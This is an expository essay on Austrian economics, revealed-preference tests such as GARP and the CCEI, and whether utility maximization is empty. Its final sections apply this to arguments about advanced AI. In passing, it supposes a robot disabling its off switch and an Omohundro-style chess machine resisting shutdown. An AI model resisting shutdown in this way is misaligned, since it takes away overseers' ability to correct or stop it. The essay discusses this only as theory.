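Austrian economists have disagreed about how we know that people act. Mises's account resembles that of Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind supplies basic concepts, such as causality, and does not learn them from experience. An essay in Mises Daily traces Mises's frequent use of the word "categories" to Kant. In a passage quoted in *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, Mises wrote that we grasp action and preference "from within", as we grasp mathematical truths. He didn't think that the categories had to hold for every possible mind, and he limited praxeology to human beings, claiming no knowledge of subhuman or superhuman action.

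Kant's approach leaves open why the world should fit the concepts our minds happen to have. Mises answered that action and reason have the same source, so reasoning about action is reasoning about something we know from the inside. Rothbard preferred to avoid the problem. According to *Was Mises Right*, he argued in 1957 that we can also learn the axiom from "broad empirical" observation, a position he associated with Aristotle. He wrote in *The Fundamentals of Human Action* that only plants and inorganic matter would completely lack motivated behavior. Israel Kirzner, who wrote his doctoral dissertation under Mises, recalled that Mises himself told him the axiom came from experience. But if we learn the axiom by observing, it could in principle turn out to be false, however unlikely that seems.

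Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German economist who worked with Rothbard, returned to Kant and mainly argued that denying the axiom is self-defeating. Arguing is an action, so anyone who argues about the axiom shows it to be true. He also thought this explained how the mind can have knowledge of the world. Someone who acts uses his body to change things, so by knowing that he acts, he knows something about the world as well as about his own thinking. This is the strongest of the three accounts if the aim is certainty, but it makes certain only that the person arguing is acting while he argues.

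For most purposes, the choice among these three accounts matters less than Austrians have supposed. A deduced conclusion is no more certain than its least certain premise, and under all three we learn from experience whether goods are scarce, whether units are interchangeable and whether people dislike work.

### Is there anything in the theorems?

In 1938 the British economist Terence Hutchison charged that propositions of pure theory are empty. He borrowed a test from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement must rule out some event we can imagine. No behavior in a market would contradict the claim that people use means to attain ends, since the candle and the morning in bed both fit it. (Critics make a similar complaint about utility maximization.)

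Mises's reply in *Human Action* was that the theorem of Pythagoras is already contained in the concept of a right-angled triangle, yet nobody would deny that it adds to our knowledge. This shows that a deduction can surprise us. But Hutchison asked whether it tells us about the world, and geometry is a risky example to use in answering him. Physicists have found that space departs slightly from Euclid's geometry, so we have to measure a large triangle to know whether it obeys the theorem. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Mises acknowledged that philosophers now regard Euclid's axioms as freely chosen postulates, but insisted that this has no bearing on praxeology, whose starting point is "a self-evident truth". He may be right about the starting point, but the assumption that horses are interchangeable is not self-evident.

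Fritz Machlup, who had studied with Mises, defended theory differently in 1955. He argued that economists need not test a fundamental assumption by itself, as long as they test it together with the other assumptions used to derive a prediction. This is a better answer to Hutchison, and it means giving up Mises's claim that experience can neither confirm nor refute the results.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick found a problem in the derivation. Rothbard held that indifference has no place in economics because action can reveal only preference, since anyone who takes one thing over another shows that he prefers it. Nozick pointed out in 1977 that the law of marginal utility depends on indifference. The law applies to a stock of interchangeable units, and units are interchangeable only if the person is indifferent between them. Rothbard used the notion himself when he described a man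 who grades one horse above the rest and "regards horses B and C indifferently".

Hoppe replied with the case of a mother who sees her two equally loved sons, Peter and Paul, drowning and can save only one. He argued that she prefers saving a son to saving none, and that which son she saves is not part of her choice. The reply works, but it means that her action alone does not show what she chose. An observer would see her save Peter, and could learn only by asking her, or by knowing her well, that she was not choosing him over Paul.

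Nozick also distinguished preference from choice. The man with six horses ranks use 8 above use 9, but he will never choose between them unless he acquires more horses, so his preference can only be a fact about what he would choose. Rothbard wrote that value scales do not exist "apart from the concrete choices of action". If he meant that, most of the scale he uses in his derivation does not exist.

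Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who had once been sympathetic to the Austrians, added in 1999 that Rothbard had misread the rival theory. Rothbard objected that utility cannot be measured, but modern consumer theory needs only a ranking. Caplan also thought that indifference could exist even if action cannot display it. Someone who takes the left-hand of two identical tins may not care which one they get. We know this from our own experience, which is the kind of evidence Mises relied on for the axiom. Walter Block, an Austrian economist, answered that indifference belongs to psychology and that economics deals only with what people show in acting, but he still faces Nozick's problem about the horses.

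### From one person to many

Friedrich Hayek, a younger Austrian economist who had worked with Mises in Vienna, set a different limit on deduction in his 1937 article "Economics and Knowledge". He accepted that the logic of choice is a priori for a single person. If we know what someone wants and believes, we can deduce which plan suits him. But economists also claim that a market reaches equilibrium, which means that different people's plans fit together.

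Suppose a baker plans to buy 100 sacks of flour at $20 each, while the only miller in town plans to sell 60 sacks at $30. Each plan makes sense given its owner's beliefs, and reasoning about either one will not reveal a mistake, but they cannot both succeed. Whether the baker and miller agree on a trade depends on what each learns about the other, how soon, and what he concludes from it. Hayek held that these facts about learning are the empirical part of economics, and that theorists had introduced them without acknowledgment by assuming that everybody already knows what he needs to know.

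Kirzner later offered an Austrian account of how the fit comes about. If flour costs $20 in one town and $30 in the next, someone alert to the difference can profit by buying in the first town and selling in the second, which drives the prices together. This account is plausible, and the purposeful pursuit of profit does follow from the concept of action. But people may fail to notice the difference, or misjudge it and make things worse. How often they get it right is the sort of fact Hayek had in mind.

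### Does a lower price make people buy more?

The law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises and more when it falls, is a natural test for the method. Rothbard's value scale seems to imply half of it. If a shopper prefers a third bag of rice to $5, he also prefers it to $4, so when the price falls he will buy at least as many bags as before. This also assumes that the fall in price does not itself change how he ranks rice against money.

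Very poor people might buy less of a staple food when its price falls. Suppose someone needs 1,800 calories a day and has 32 coins to spend. A bowl of rice provides 300 calories and a portion of meat 100, and each costs 4 coins. He prefers meat, so he eats as much of it as he can afford while still getting enough calories, which means 5 bowls of rice and 3 portions of meat. If the price of rice drops to 2 coins, he switches to 4 bowls and 6 portions. He eats less rice because the money he saves on it lets him buy more meat. The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall described such a case in 1895 and credited it to Robert Giffen.

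Ordinary consumer theory captures the effect in a simple formula for the price elasticity, ε, counted as negative when people buy less at a higher price:

ε = εₕ − b × ε_w

Here εₕ is the effect the price would have if the buyer were compensated for the lost purchasing power, and it is never positive. The term b is the share of the budget spent on the good, and ε_w is the percentage change in consumption when the buyer becomes 1% richer. If rice takes half the budget, εₕ is −0.1 and ε_w is −0.8, then ε = −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3, and the law of demand fails. If rice takes a hundredth of the budget, ε is about −0.09 and the law holds.

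For a century nobody had a convincing real case. Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, looked for one with a field experiment in China. They recruited 1,300 poor urban households, half in Hunan in the south, where people live mainly on rice, and half in Gansu in the northwest, where they live mainly on wheat. For five months in 2006, randomly chosen households received vouchers that took 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off each 500 grams of their staple. The largest discount was a quarter of the average price of rice, which was 1.2 yuan. Before, during and after the subsidy, household members listed everything they had eaten the previous day.

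Among all the Hunan households, a 1% rise in the price of rice went with a 0.22% rise in consumption, which could easily have been chance. But the theory predicts Giffen behavior only among people who are poor and can still afford something besides the staple, since a household that eats nothing but rice has no meat to give up. Among households that got less than 80% of their calories from rice, the increase was 0.45%, which was unlikely to be chance. Among those above 80%, consumption fell when the price rose. Jensen and Miller still found the result for the first group when they moved the dividing line between 70% and 90%.

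The evidence from Gansu was weaker. Jensen and Miller found that demand for wheat rose with its price only among households that got 40% to 60% of their calories from wheat flour. They picked that range partly by looking at the results, and acknowledged the danger of searching many ranges for an effect. They suggested that Gansu fitted the theory badly because most households there ate almost no meat.

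Austrian economists usually answer that Giffen cases leave the law intact. They say the law applies only to choices made on an unchanged scale of values, and that cheap rice changed the Hunan households' scales by making them richer. This is logically correct, but an official cannot use a law defended this way to predict whether a rice subsidy will make poor families eat more rice. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments, reported no evidence that the subsidy improved nutrition, and signs that it may have reduced calorie intake in Hunan.

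The experiment also weakens Mises's case against learning from experience. He thought nobody could isolate one cause in human affairs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even though it does not hold everything else fixed for any one household, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce is evidence of the vouchers' effect. Mises also claimed that a statistician who finds that 10% more potatoes lowered the price by 8% has learned nothing about potatoes in another country or at another time. That goes too far, but he was right that such findings may not carry over. The response to price differed between Hunan and Gansu, and even between poor families in the same province.

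The official can deduce with certainty that if a family eats less rice after the price falls, the way it ranks rice against money must also have changed. He cannot deduce how many grams less it will eat or how soon, and even whether it eats less or more depends on the family's finances. Jensen and Miller noted that a household able to spread the gain from five months of vouchers over a lifetime would hardly feel richer, and so would have little reason to cut back on rice. The official has to look at what a household buys to find out which kind it is.

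## How can choices show whether someone is maximizing anything?

A family that eats less rice when rice gets cheaper may be choosing as consistently as one that eats more, so neither response shows whether the family maximizes utility. Economists can test this without knowing what the family likes, by looking for contradictions among its purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, economists infer that the shopper likes the first at least as much as the second. This inference is called revealed preference. Some philosophers doubt that choices show what people prefer, but the inference at least allows a list of purchases to count against the claim that the shopper maximizes utility.

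### From two purchases to any number

Paul Samuelson proposed the first such test in 1938. According to *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001), he showed that economists could think about rational choice using only observable data. His condition, the weak axiom, compares two purchases at a time. Someone who buys A when they could have afforded B must not buy B on another day when they could have afforded A.

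A shopper can meet this condition and still go round in circles. Suppose she spends $2 on one piece of fruit on each of three days:

| | Apple | Pear | Plum | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | apple |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | pear |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | plum |

Suppose a shopper chooses an apple over a cheaper pear one day, a pear over a cheaper plum the next, and a plum over a cheaper apple on the third. No two of these choices contradict each other, because the third fruit is too expensive for her each day. But no utility function can rank apple above pear, pear above plum and plum above apple. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's condition to rule out cycles of any length.

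Samuelson and Houthakker reasoned about a complete demand function, which gives what a person would buy at every price and income, but real data are a finite list of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the exact condition such a list must meet to be consistent with maximizing utility. In 1982 Hal Varian restated it as the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) and suggested a fast way to check it by computer. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that GARP allows for indifference, which Houthakker's condition did not, so a shopper who likes two baskets equally may buy one today and the other tomorrow at the same prices.

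To state GARP exactly, let xₜ be the basket a shopper bought on occasion t and pₜ the prices she faced. Then she spent pₜ·xₜ, and the basket from occasion s would have cost her pₜ·xₛ at the same prices.

1. Write xₜ R⁰ xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ. She bought basket t when she could have afforded basket s.
2. Write xₜ R xₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.
3. The purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever xₜ R xₛ, pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

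In words, if her purchases imply that she likes basket t at least as much as basket s, then t must have cost at least as much as s on the day she bought s. Otherwise she could have bought t and spent the leftover money on something else she wanted.

Afriat's theorem is that, for any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ > 0, such that Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all s and t.
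- Some utility function that is never satiated fits the purchases. That is, each xₜ has the highest utility of all the baskets that cost no more than pₜ·xₜ.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them.

So a utility function that the shopper might have been maximizing exists only if the purchases contain no contradiction, and in that case we can always construct one. "Never satiated" means that for every basket there is another close to it that the shopper likes better. Without this requirement the theorem would be useless, because any purchases would maximize the utility of a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. We can read Uₜ as the utility of purchase t and λₜ as the extra utility another dollar would have brought that day.

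The last two statements imply that if any insatiable utility function fits the purchases, so does a concave one, which is roughly a function on which further units never add more than earlier ones did. Data of this kind can therefore never show that a shopper's utility function isn't concave.

### How bad is a contradiction?

A hypothetical shopper with $10 buys 2 units of one good at $1 each and 4 units of another at $2 each, or (2, 4). When the prices swap, he again has $10 and buys (4, 2).

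| | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | $10, bought | $8 |
| (4, 2) | $8 | $10, bought |

Each time, he bought the basket that cost $10 when the other cost $8, so he violates GARP. Afriat's numbers would have to satisfy U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive, each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

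GARP gives only a pass or a fail, but we may want to distinguish a shopper who could have saved a cent from one who could have saved half his budget. Afriat proposed the usual score for this, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). We choose a number e between 0 and 1 and count another basket as affordable only if it cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the CCEI is the highest e at which no contradiction remains (or the limit from below, if there is no highest value). Our shopper spent $10 each time and passed up a basket that cost $8. At e = 0.9 we allow him $9, which is more than the other basket cost, so his choices still contradict each other. The same happens at any e above 0.8. At e = 0.8 the other basket costs exactly the $8 we allow him, so neither purchase shows a strict preference, the contradiction is gone, and his CCEI is 0.8.

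Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a score based on what a trader could take from him. The trader buys (2, 4) for $8 when prices are (2, 1) and sells it to him for $10 when they are (1, 2), and does the reverse with (4, 2). The money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of the shopper's spending:

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (2 + 2)/(10 + 10) = 20%

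The trader is imaginary, and the index does not depend on anyone actually exploiting the shopper. For a longer cycle, we add up the savings from every step.

The two scores agree here, but they can differ. If the baskets he passed up had cost $5 and $8, the money pump index would be (5 + 2)/20, or 35%, but the CCEI would still be 0.8. The CCEI depends only on the smallest percentage saving in a cycle, however large the others are.

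### Would random choices pass?

Most people who picked points at random on this shopper's two budget lines would satisfy GARP. A random chooser violates it only if each basket falls on the third of its line that would have cost $10 or less at the other day's prices, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If the shopper had $30 on the second day, a violation would be impossible. He could then afford every basket from the first day, but any basket that used up his $30 would have cost more than $10 on the first day. Household surveys often resemble this $30 case, since incomes vary more than prices and the budget lines rarely cross.

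In 1987, Stephen Bronars suggested measuring a test's power (its ability to catch violators) by simulating people who choose at random on the actual budget lines and counting how many violate GARP. Our two-line test has a power of 1/9.

In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) combined a test's power and its pass rate into one score. They used the game theorist Reinhard Selten's formula r − a, where r is the share of people who pass and a is the share of all possible choices that would pass. For our two lines, a is 8/9, so if 95% of shoppers passed, the theory would score only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel of households and warned that it can radically change our view of how well the theory has done.

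### How consistent are people?

Economists have run GARP tests on students, children, psychiatric patients and capuchin monkeys. Most of the tests found few violations, but many had little power to detect them. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) designed a more demanding test for a large sample of Dutch adults.

The 1,182 participants each made 25 decisions. For each one, a screen showed a straight line of possible ways to divide points between a blue account and a red one. On one sample line, a person could choose 20 blue points and 41 red, or take more risk with 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. It drew a new line for each decision, so the lines often crossed. At the end, it picked one of the 25 rounds and paid one euro for every four points that counted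 in that round.

The participants' average CCEI was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, against about 5% of the simulated choosers. Only 22.8% of the participants had no GARP violations, but every simulated chooser had at least one. Because random choosers almost never pass, *a* is close to zero and the theory scores about 0.23 on Beatty and Crawford's measure, far better than in the imaginary test that 95% of shoppers passed.

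Consistency scores averaged 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for those 65 and over. The most educated group averaged 0.899 and the least educated 0.863. A score one standard deviation (0.14 points) higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and family structure. Adding controls for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test changed this estimate little. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that matters well beyond the laboratory.

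That may be right, but nobody assigned consistency to people at random, so something unmeasured could explain both the scores and the wealth. The link also depends on how one measures consistency and wealth. When Choi and colleagues replaced the CCEI with the largest number of a person's choices that are consistent with each other, the link remained. When they used an index of Varian's instead, it was weaker and significant only at the 10% level. When they measured wealth in euros instead of proportionally, chance could easily have produced the link with either replacement.

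Supermarket data look worse for consistency at first. Echenique and colleagues followed the food purchases of 494 households in an American Midwestern city for two years, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP. All but one of them already violated it with just two purchases, so Houthakker's longer cycles hardly mattered in practice. (With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and Echenique and colleagues stopped at cycles of four.)

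Most violations were small. The average money pump index was about 6%, or $12.80 of the $213 a household typically spent in a month. The recorded prices also left out coupons, so some apparent contradictions may have come from wrong prices. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational when they assumed price errors about as large as the coupon discounts. Their test rejects too rarely by construction, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size to reject even about 5% of the cases.

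This analysis also assumes that what a household buys outside the food aisles doesn't affect how it ranks foods. If it does, consistent people can appear inconsistent. A household might also appear inconsistent because it contains several people with different tastes, each of them consistent. But smaller households had larger violations, which we wouldn't expect if that were the explanation.

Bronars's benchmark failed badly here. When Echenique and colleagues simulated random spending on the same budgets, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones. This is probably because random spending spread over many brands averages out, whereas real families buy a few brands and switch between them. Echenique and colleagues concluded that random choice is a poor stand-in for irrationality, because there are many ways to be irrational and some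 are easier to detect than others.

### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

Many studies say that a shopper with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of his income. Echenique (2021) objected to this description in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. Wasting income means that the shopper could have spent less and been just as well off, but no utility function fits his choices, so it is unclear what "as well off" would mean for him.

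Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defended the score by interpreting it more carefully. A CCEI of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the shopper could never have saved more than 20% by buying an equally good basket, and that no utility function gives a lower limit. For the shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), one such function is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. It gives both baskets a utility of 8, and at either set of prices the cheapest basket with that utility costs $8. Echenique had already accepted this wording from an earlier version of their note. Under this wording, the score describes the best-fitting utility function, which need not be anything the shopper cares about.

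Echenique had a more serious objection to using the score to rank people. He imagined Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. One leads them to spend 90% of their money on the first good, and the other leads them to spend 90% on the second. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Echenique found prices at which both score 0.8, even though Alice is surely more consistent. In another example, the score goes up as the two sets of tastes become more different.

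Scores also depend on the budgets people face. Suppose someone spends 98% of her money on the second of three goods one day and 98% on the third good the next day. Echenique gave one pair of price lists at which her CCEI is about 0.2 and another at which she passes GARP, although simulated random choosers would do equally well on both pairs. We should therefore compare scores only among people who faced similar budgets, and even then a small difference means little. There is also no natural passing mark, and Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons".

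The CCEI can be 1 when someone violates GARP. Suppose tea and coffee both cost $1 a cup and a man buys ten teas. The next day tea costs 50 cents, coffee still costs $1, and he buys ten coffees. He could have bought the coffees for exactly $10 on the first day and the teas for $5 on the second, so his choices violate GARP. But the first comparison no longer counts when e is below 1, so his CCEI is 1, while his money pump index is 25%.

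Andrews (2026) wants to use these scores to evaluate and train AI systems. In *Revealed Rationality*, he proved that the problem almost never arises if researchers draw prices at random from a continuous range and people spend their whole budget. He also pointed out a drawback of money pump indices, which is that they can jump when choices change only slightly. If the man had bought a few more drops of coffee on the second day, he could not have afforded that day's purchases on the first day, and his index would have fallen from 25% to zero.

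### What a perfect score leaves open

A shopper who passes GARP has shown only that her purchases are consistent with some utility function. Suppose she always has $12 and spends half of it on each of two goods. At prices (1, 2) she buys (6, 3), and at prices (2, 1) she buys (3, 6). Each basket would have cost $15 at the other prices, which she couldn't afford, so her choices don't contradict each other.

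These purchases maximize x × y. They also maximize the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. At prices (1, 3), however, she would buy (6, 2) if she were maximizing x × y and (12, 0) if she were maximizing the other function. More purchases at different prices would narrow the possibilities. Crawford and De Rock describe how economists calculate the range of choices consistent with a person's past ones, but with few observations the range can be wide.

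If she keeps splitting her money in half, she will pass every future test, because that rule always maximizes x × y, and she can follow it without ever comparing two baskets. Like the firm that always adds 25% to its costs, she may be following a habit, and we can't tell from her purchases whether she would drop it if it stopped working well for her.

Passing doesn't show that tastes are stable either. Echenique and colleagues expected households' choices to contradict each other more between summer and winter, as demand for ice cream changed. They found no such pattern and took this as support for stable preferences. But they also noted that shops tend to cut a product's price when demand for it peaks. A family that wants more ice cream in July, when it is also cheaper, can change its tastes every year without violating GARP.

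Consistent choices can also be foolish. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point in the blue account would pass the consistency test perfectly, because the choices would match those of a person who valued only blue points. If a line offered at most 50 blue points or 100 red, that person would take an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100.

Finally, GARP does not test for expected utility, even when the options are gambles, as they were for the Dutch participants, because a person whose preferences violate the independence axiom can still satisfy it. Echenique and Kota Saito published a stricter condition in 2015. As Andrews explains, choices among gambles meet it exactly when they maximize expected utility for some concave utility function and some set of personal probabilities.

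## Is the claim that agents maximize utility empty?

A shopper's purchases can violate GARP only because economists have already decided what he was choosing between. They count coffee on Monday and coffee on Tuesday as the same good. If we treat them as different goods, he never faces the same choice twice, and nothing he buys can contradict anything else he buys. Critics of economics suspect that some redescription of this kind is always available. Their charge runs as follows:

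1. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks what it did above everything else it could have done.
2. So "this agent maximizes a utility function" is true of every agent, however it behaves.
3. A claim that is true however an agent behaves excludes nothing, so it predicts nothing.

### A utility function for any behavior

The first premise is easy to prove. Imagine a robot with one arm, which it swings left or right once a second, following a fixed list in its memory and ignoring its surroundings. In its first three seconds it goes left, right, right. If that sequence has a utility of 1 and the other seven possible sequences have a utility of 0, the robot has achieved the highest utility it could.

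We can do the same for everything a system would do in any circumstances. Let h be a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let π be its policy, the rule that fixes its next action π(h). Then define

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise,

and add up the points over T steps. A system that follows π gets T points whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is also T. A system that departs from π even once gets at most T − 1.

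If the system can affect how long it lasts, the definition should also set u to 0 at every step after the first departure from π. Otherwise the robot could gain by skipping a single swing to disable its off switch and then collecting points for years.

This recipe also works for a rock, whose policy is to do nothing. An even simpler function, which Afriat had to exclude, gives everything the same utility.

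None of this conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axioms restrict an agent's preferences among lotteries once we have defined the prizes. If the prizes are entire histories, an observer sees only one of them happen, and one history is not enough to show that the agent's preferences are circular.

The function u is also useless for forecasting. We need to know π already to write u down, and if we know π, we can read which way the robot will swing next from its list.

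### The last apple

Whether the claim has any content therefore depends on how we describe the options. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes an illustration of this by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes nothing when the fruit basket contains one apple, but takes an apple when it contains two. She has chosen taking nothing over taking an apple and then the reverse, which violates Samuelson's weak axiom.

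The guest is being polite. She ranks an apple that leaves one for somebody else above no apple, and no apple above the last apple. Both her choices fit this ranking, and they are inconsistent only if we ignore whether the apple is the last one. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

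Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile Sen's example with the standard theory. They add a list of forbidden choices, such as taking the apple when it is the only one, and require the guest to choose the best of the remaining options. Her choices can fail this test if we know the list beforehand. But Bossert and Suzumura allow any list that leaves at least one option open. If we write the list after seeing what the guest chose, we can forbid everything else, and she will pass the test whatever she chose.

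Sen's second example doesn't depend on manners. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the house from the longer menu. Tea in a house where people take cocaine is a different prospect from tea in a house that is probably free of it, although both menus list it as "tea".

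In both examples the finer description seems right, whereas distinguishing Monday's coffee from Tuesday's seems like a trick. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This fits the examples well, but it requires judging which preferences are rational, which revealed preference theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

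### What choices leave out

Sen (1977) had already argued, in *Rational Fools*, that the claim that everyone is selfish is empty if we define people's interests by what they choose. An egoist, an altruist and a political militant will then all appear to maximize their own utility "in this enchanted world of definitions". Sen noted that Joseph Butler had preached against this way of defining self-interest in the 1720s.

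Sen did not think the theory was completely empty, since people can choose inconsistently, but he worried that we would have trouble recognizing when they do. Someone who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may be inconsistent, may like variety, or may have changed their mind about fish. Sen guessed that in a poll of economists, some would say the theory could not be tested, some that it had survived every test so far, and some that it was obviously false.

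In a 1973 article, Sen argued that the approach assumes too little, because we have other ways to learn what people prefer, such as asking them. He thought it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. A passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) extends this criticism to the preference ordering itself. Economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual behavior, and Sen thought that someone with no use for distinctions among these "must be a bit of a fool".

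Hausman stressed that choices reveal a person's preferences only if we know what the person believes. Shakespeare's Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have waited for her to wake, but his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. With Savage's theory we can infer both beliefs and utilities from choices, but only after we have described the outcomes, so we can't use the theory to decide how finely to describe them.

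### Two defenses of studying choices alone

The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the narrow approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011) against colleagues who wanted to test economic models with brain scans and psychological measurements. They argued that economists designed their models to explain choices, so other kinds of data can neither confirm nor refute them. In their view, if a theory inspired by brain scans predicts different choices from an existing model, economists can test it by observing choices, and if it predicts the same choices, they have no reason to prefer it.

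A writer for Econlib (2006) agreed that a discovery about cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer almost define economics as separate from psychology. One can also reject brain scans as evidence in economics and still think that beliefs and desires belong in it.

The apple example shows what is right in their defense and what is missing from it. We could test whether the guest is being polite by observing another choice, for instance by leaving her alone with the last apple. If she takes it, her manners explain all three choices. But we only thought of this test because we had a guess about her reasons. Someone who knew only that she had chosen "nothing" and then "apple" would not know which choice to observe next.

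Another defense is that Sen and his followers are wrong to expect an economic agent to resemble a person. In *The Economic Agent*, Ross defined an agent as anything we attribute a utility function to. Such an agent must satisfy a version of the weak axiom, but the definition doesn't require it to have feelings or a body.

Ross thinks this fits economics since the 1930s better than the assumption that each agent corresponds to one human being. Jevons's agent was human, or at least the part of a human that wants food and comfort. Samuelson worked from market demand and said he was not concerned with the psychology behind it. For Ross, "agent" is a technical term like "income". Economists define income as the most one could spend in a year without becoming poorer, and nobody thinks they should drop the concept because it differs from the salary on a payslip.

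Ross's definition answers the complaint that economic agents are unlike people, but it makes the charge of emptiness harder to answer. If a woman's choices in the morning contradict her choices in the evening, we could say that she is two agents, each of them consistent. If we can do this as often as we like, we can assign every choice its own agent, and no agent will ever violate the axiom. The definition rules something out only if we decide in advance which choices belong to the same agent.

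### The same charge against arguments about AI

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the universal construction against a popular coherence argument about advanced AI. The argument holds that capable agents will maximize expected utility because agents that don't can be made to lose something for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn of the dangers of advanced AI, had argued that enough optimization will remove any incoherence that humans could easily predict, so a very capable system will look coherent to us. Many people then concluded that such a system will pursue some goal relentlessly.

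Shah accepted that a very capable system will look like a maximizer, but pointed out that every system does, including the robot that swings its arm according to a list. The robot has no goal in any ordinary sense, so we can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

The dangers that Omohundro described depend on goals. His chess machine resists being switched off because its utility counts games it has not yet won. The robot's utility function rewards only the next movement on its list, so if somebody switches it off halfway through, it has still earned every point available to it.

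Shah answered the objection that the robot is too stupid to worry about by saying that a system could contain an excellent model of the world and not use it when choosing what to do. He agreed that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, and no coherence theorem implies it. He thought that people probably would build systems with goals, because such systems are useful. He objected to the idea that mathematics alone shows that AI systems will have goals.

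### Utility over states of the world

Shah's construction works because it assigns utility to histories, including the system's own actions. Suppose we instead require utility to depend only on the state of the world at each moment. Over three seconds, the robot's arm is on the left, then the right, then the right again, though the robot could have kept it on either side throughout. If the left is worth 1 point a second and the right nothing, this sequence earns 1 point, while staying on the left earns 3. If the values are reversed, the sequence earns 2 points, while staying on the right earns 3. The robot's sequence is optimal only if both positions are worth the same, in which case every sequence is optimal.

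So if we restrict utility to states and rule out indifference, the robot is not a maximizer, and the claim that a system maximizes utility excludes some behavior. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines this restriction. In an example that resembles the money pump, an agent pays $150 in all to go from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back again. The agent has wasted the money if it cares only about its location, but if it cares about whole histories, it may value the round trip itself.

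Ngo found that the restriction excludes too much. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and a musician may want to play an entire song. The state of the world at the end may not show whether either of them succeeded, yet neither goal is irrational. He also pointed out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of histories. (He later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his broad conclusion.)

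The restriction can also exclude too little. A traveler who returns to San Francisco is a little older and has new memories, so strictly speaking the traveler never returns to the same state. If the state of the robot's world includes the time on a clock, we can give a high utility to states such as "arm on the left at one second past noon", and the whole list becomes optimal again. To prevent this, we have to group states by a few features that can recur, such as which city the traveler is in.

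One proposal is to group two histories as the same outcome if no process that might have shaped the system would distinguish between them. No training process is likely to distinguish left, right, right from right, left, right, so no utility function can single out the robot's list. But a training process might well penalize electricity use. In that case a robot that swings its arm for no reason does worse than one that keeps still, and we should expect training to remove the habit. This is a real prediction, but it depends on a factual claim about what training rewards.

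### Utility functions that are short

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah that we should ask whether treating a system as a maximizer is a good way to predict it. He proposed calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as a maximizer.

The robot fails this test. Suppose its list contains 1,000 movements in random order. A program that prints them needs about 1,000 bits for the list and a few more for the print instruction. A program that treats the robot as a maximizer needs the same 1,000 bits in its utility function, because only the list determines which movements earn points. It also needs a model of the world and a method for finding the best action, so it will always be longer. By contrast, we can predict many of a chess program's moves by asking what would win the game, which is much easier than working through its code by hand.

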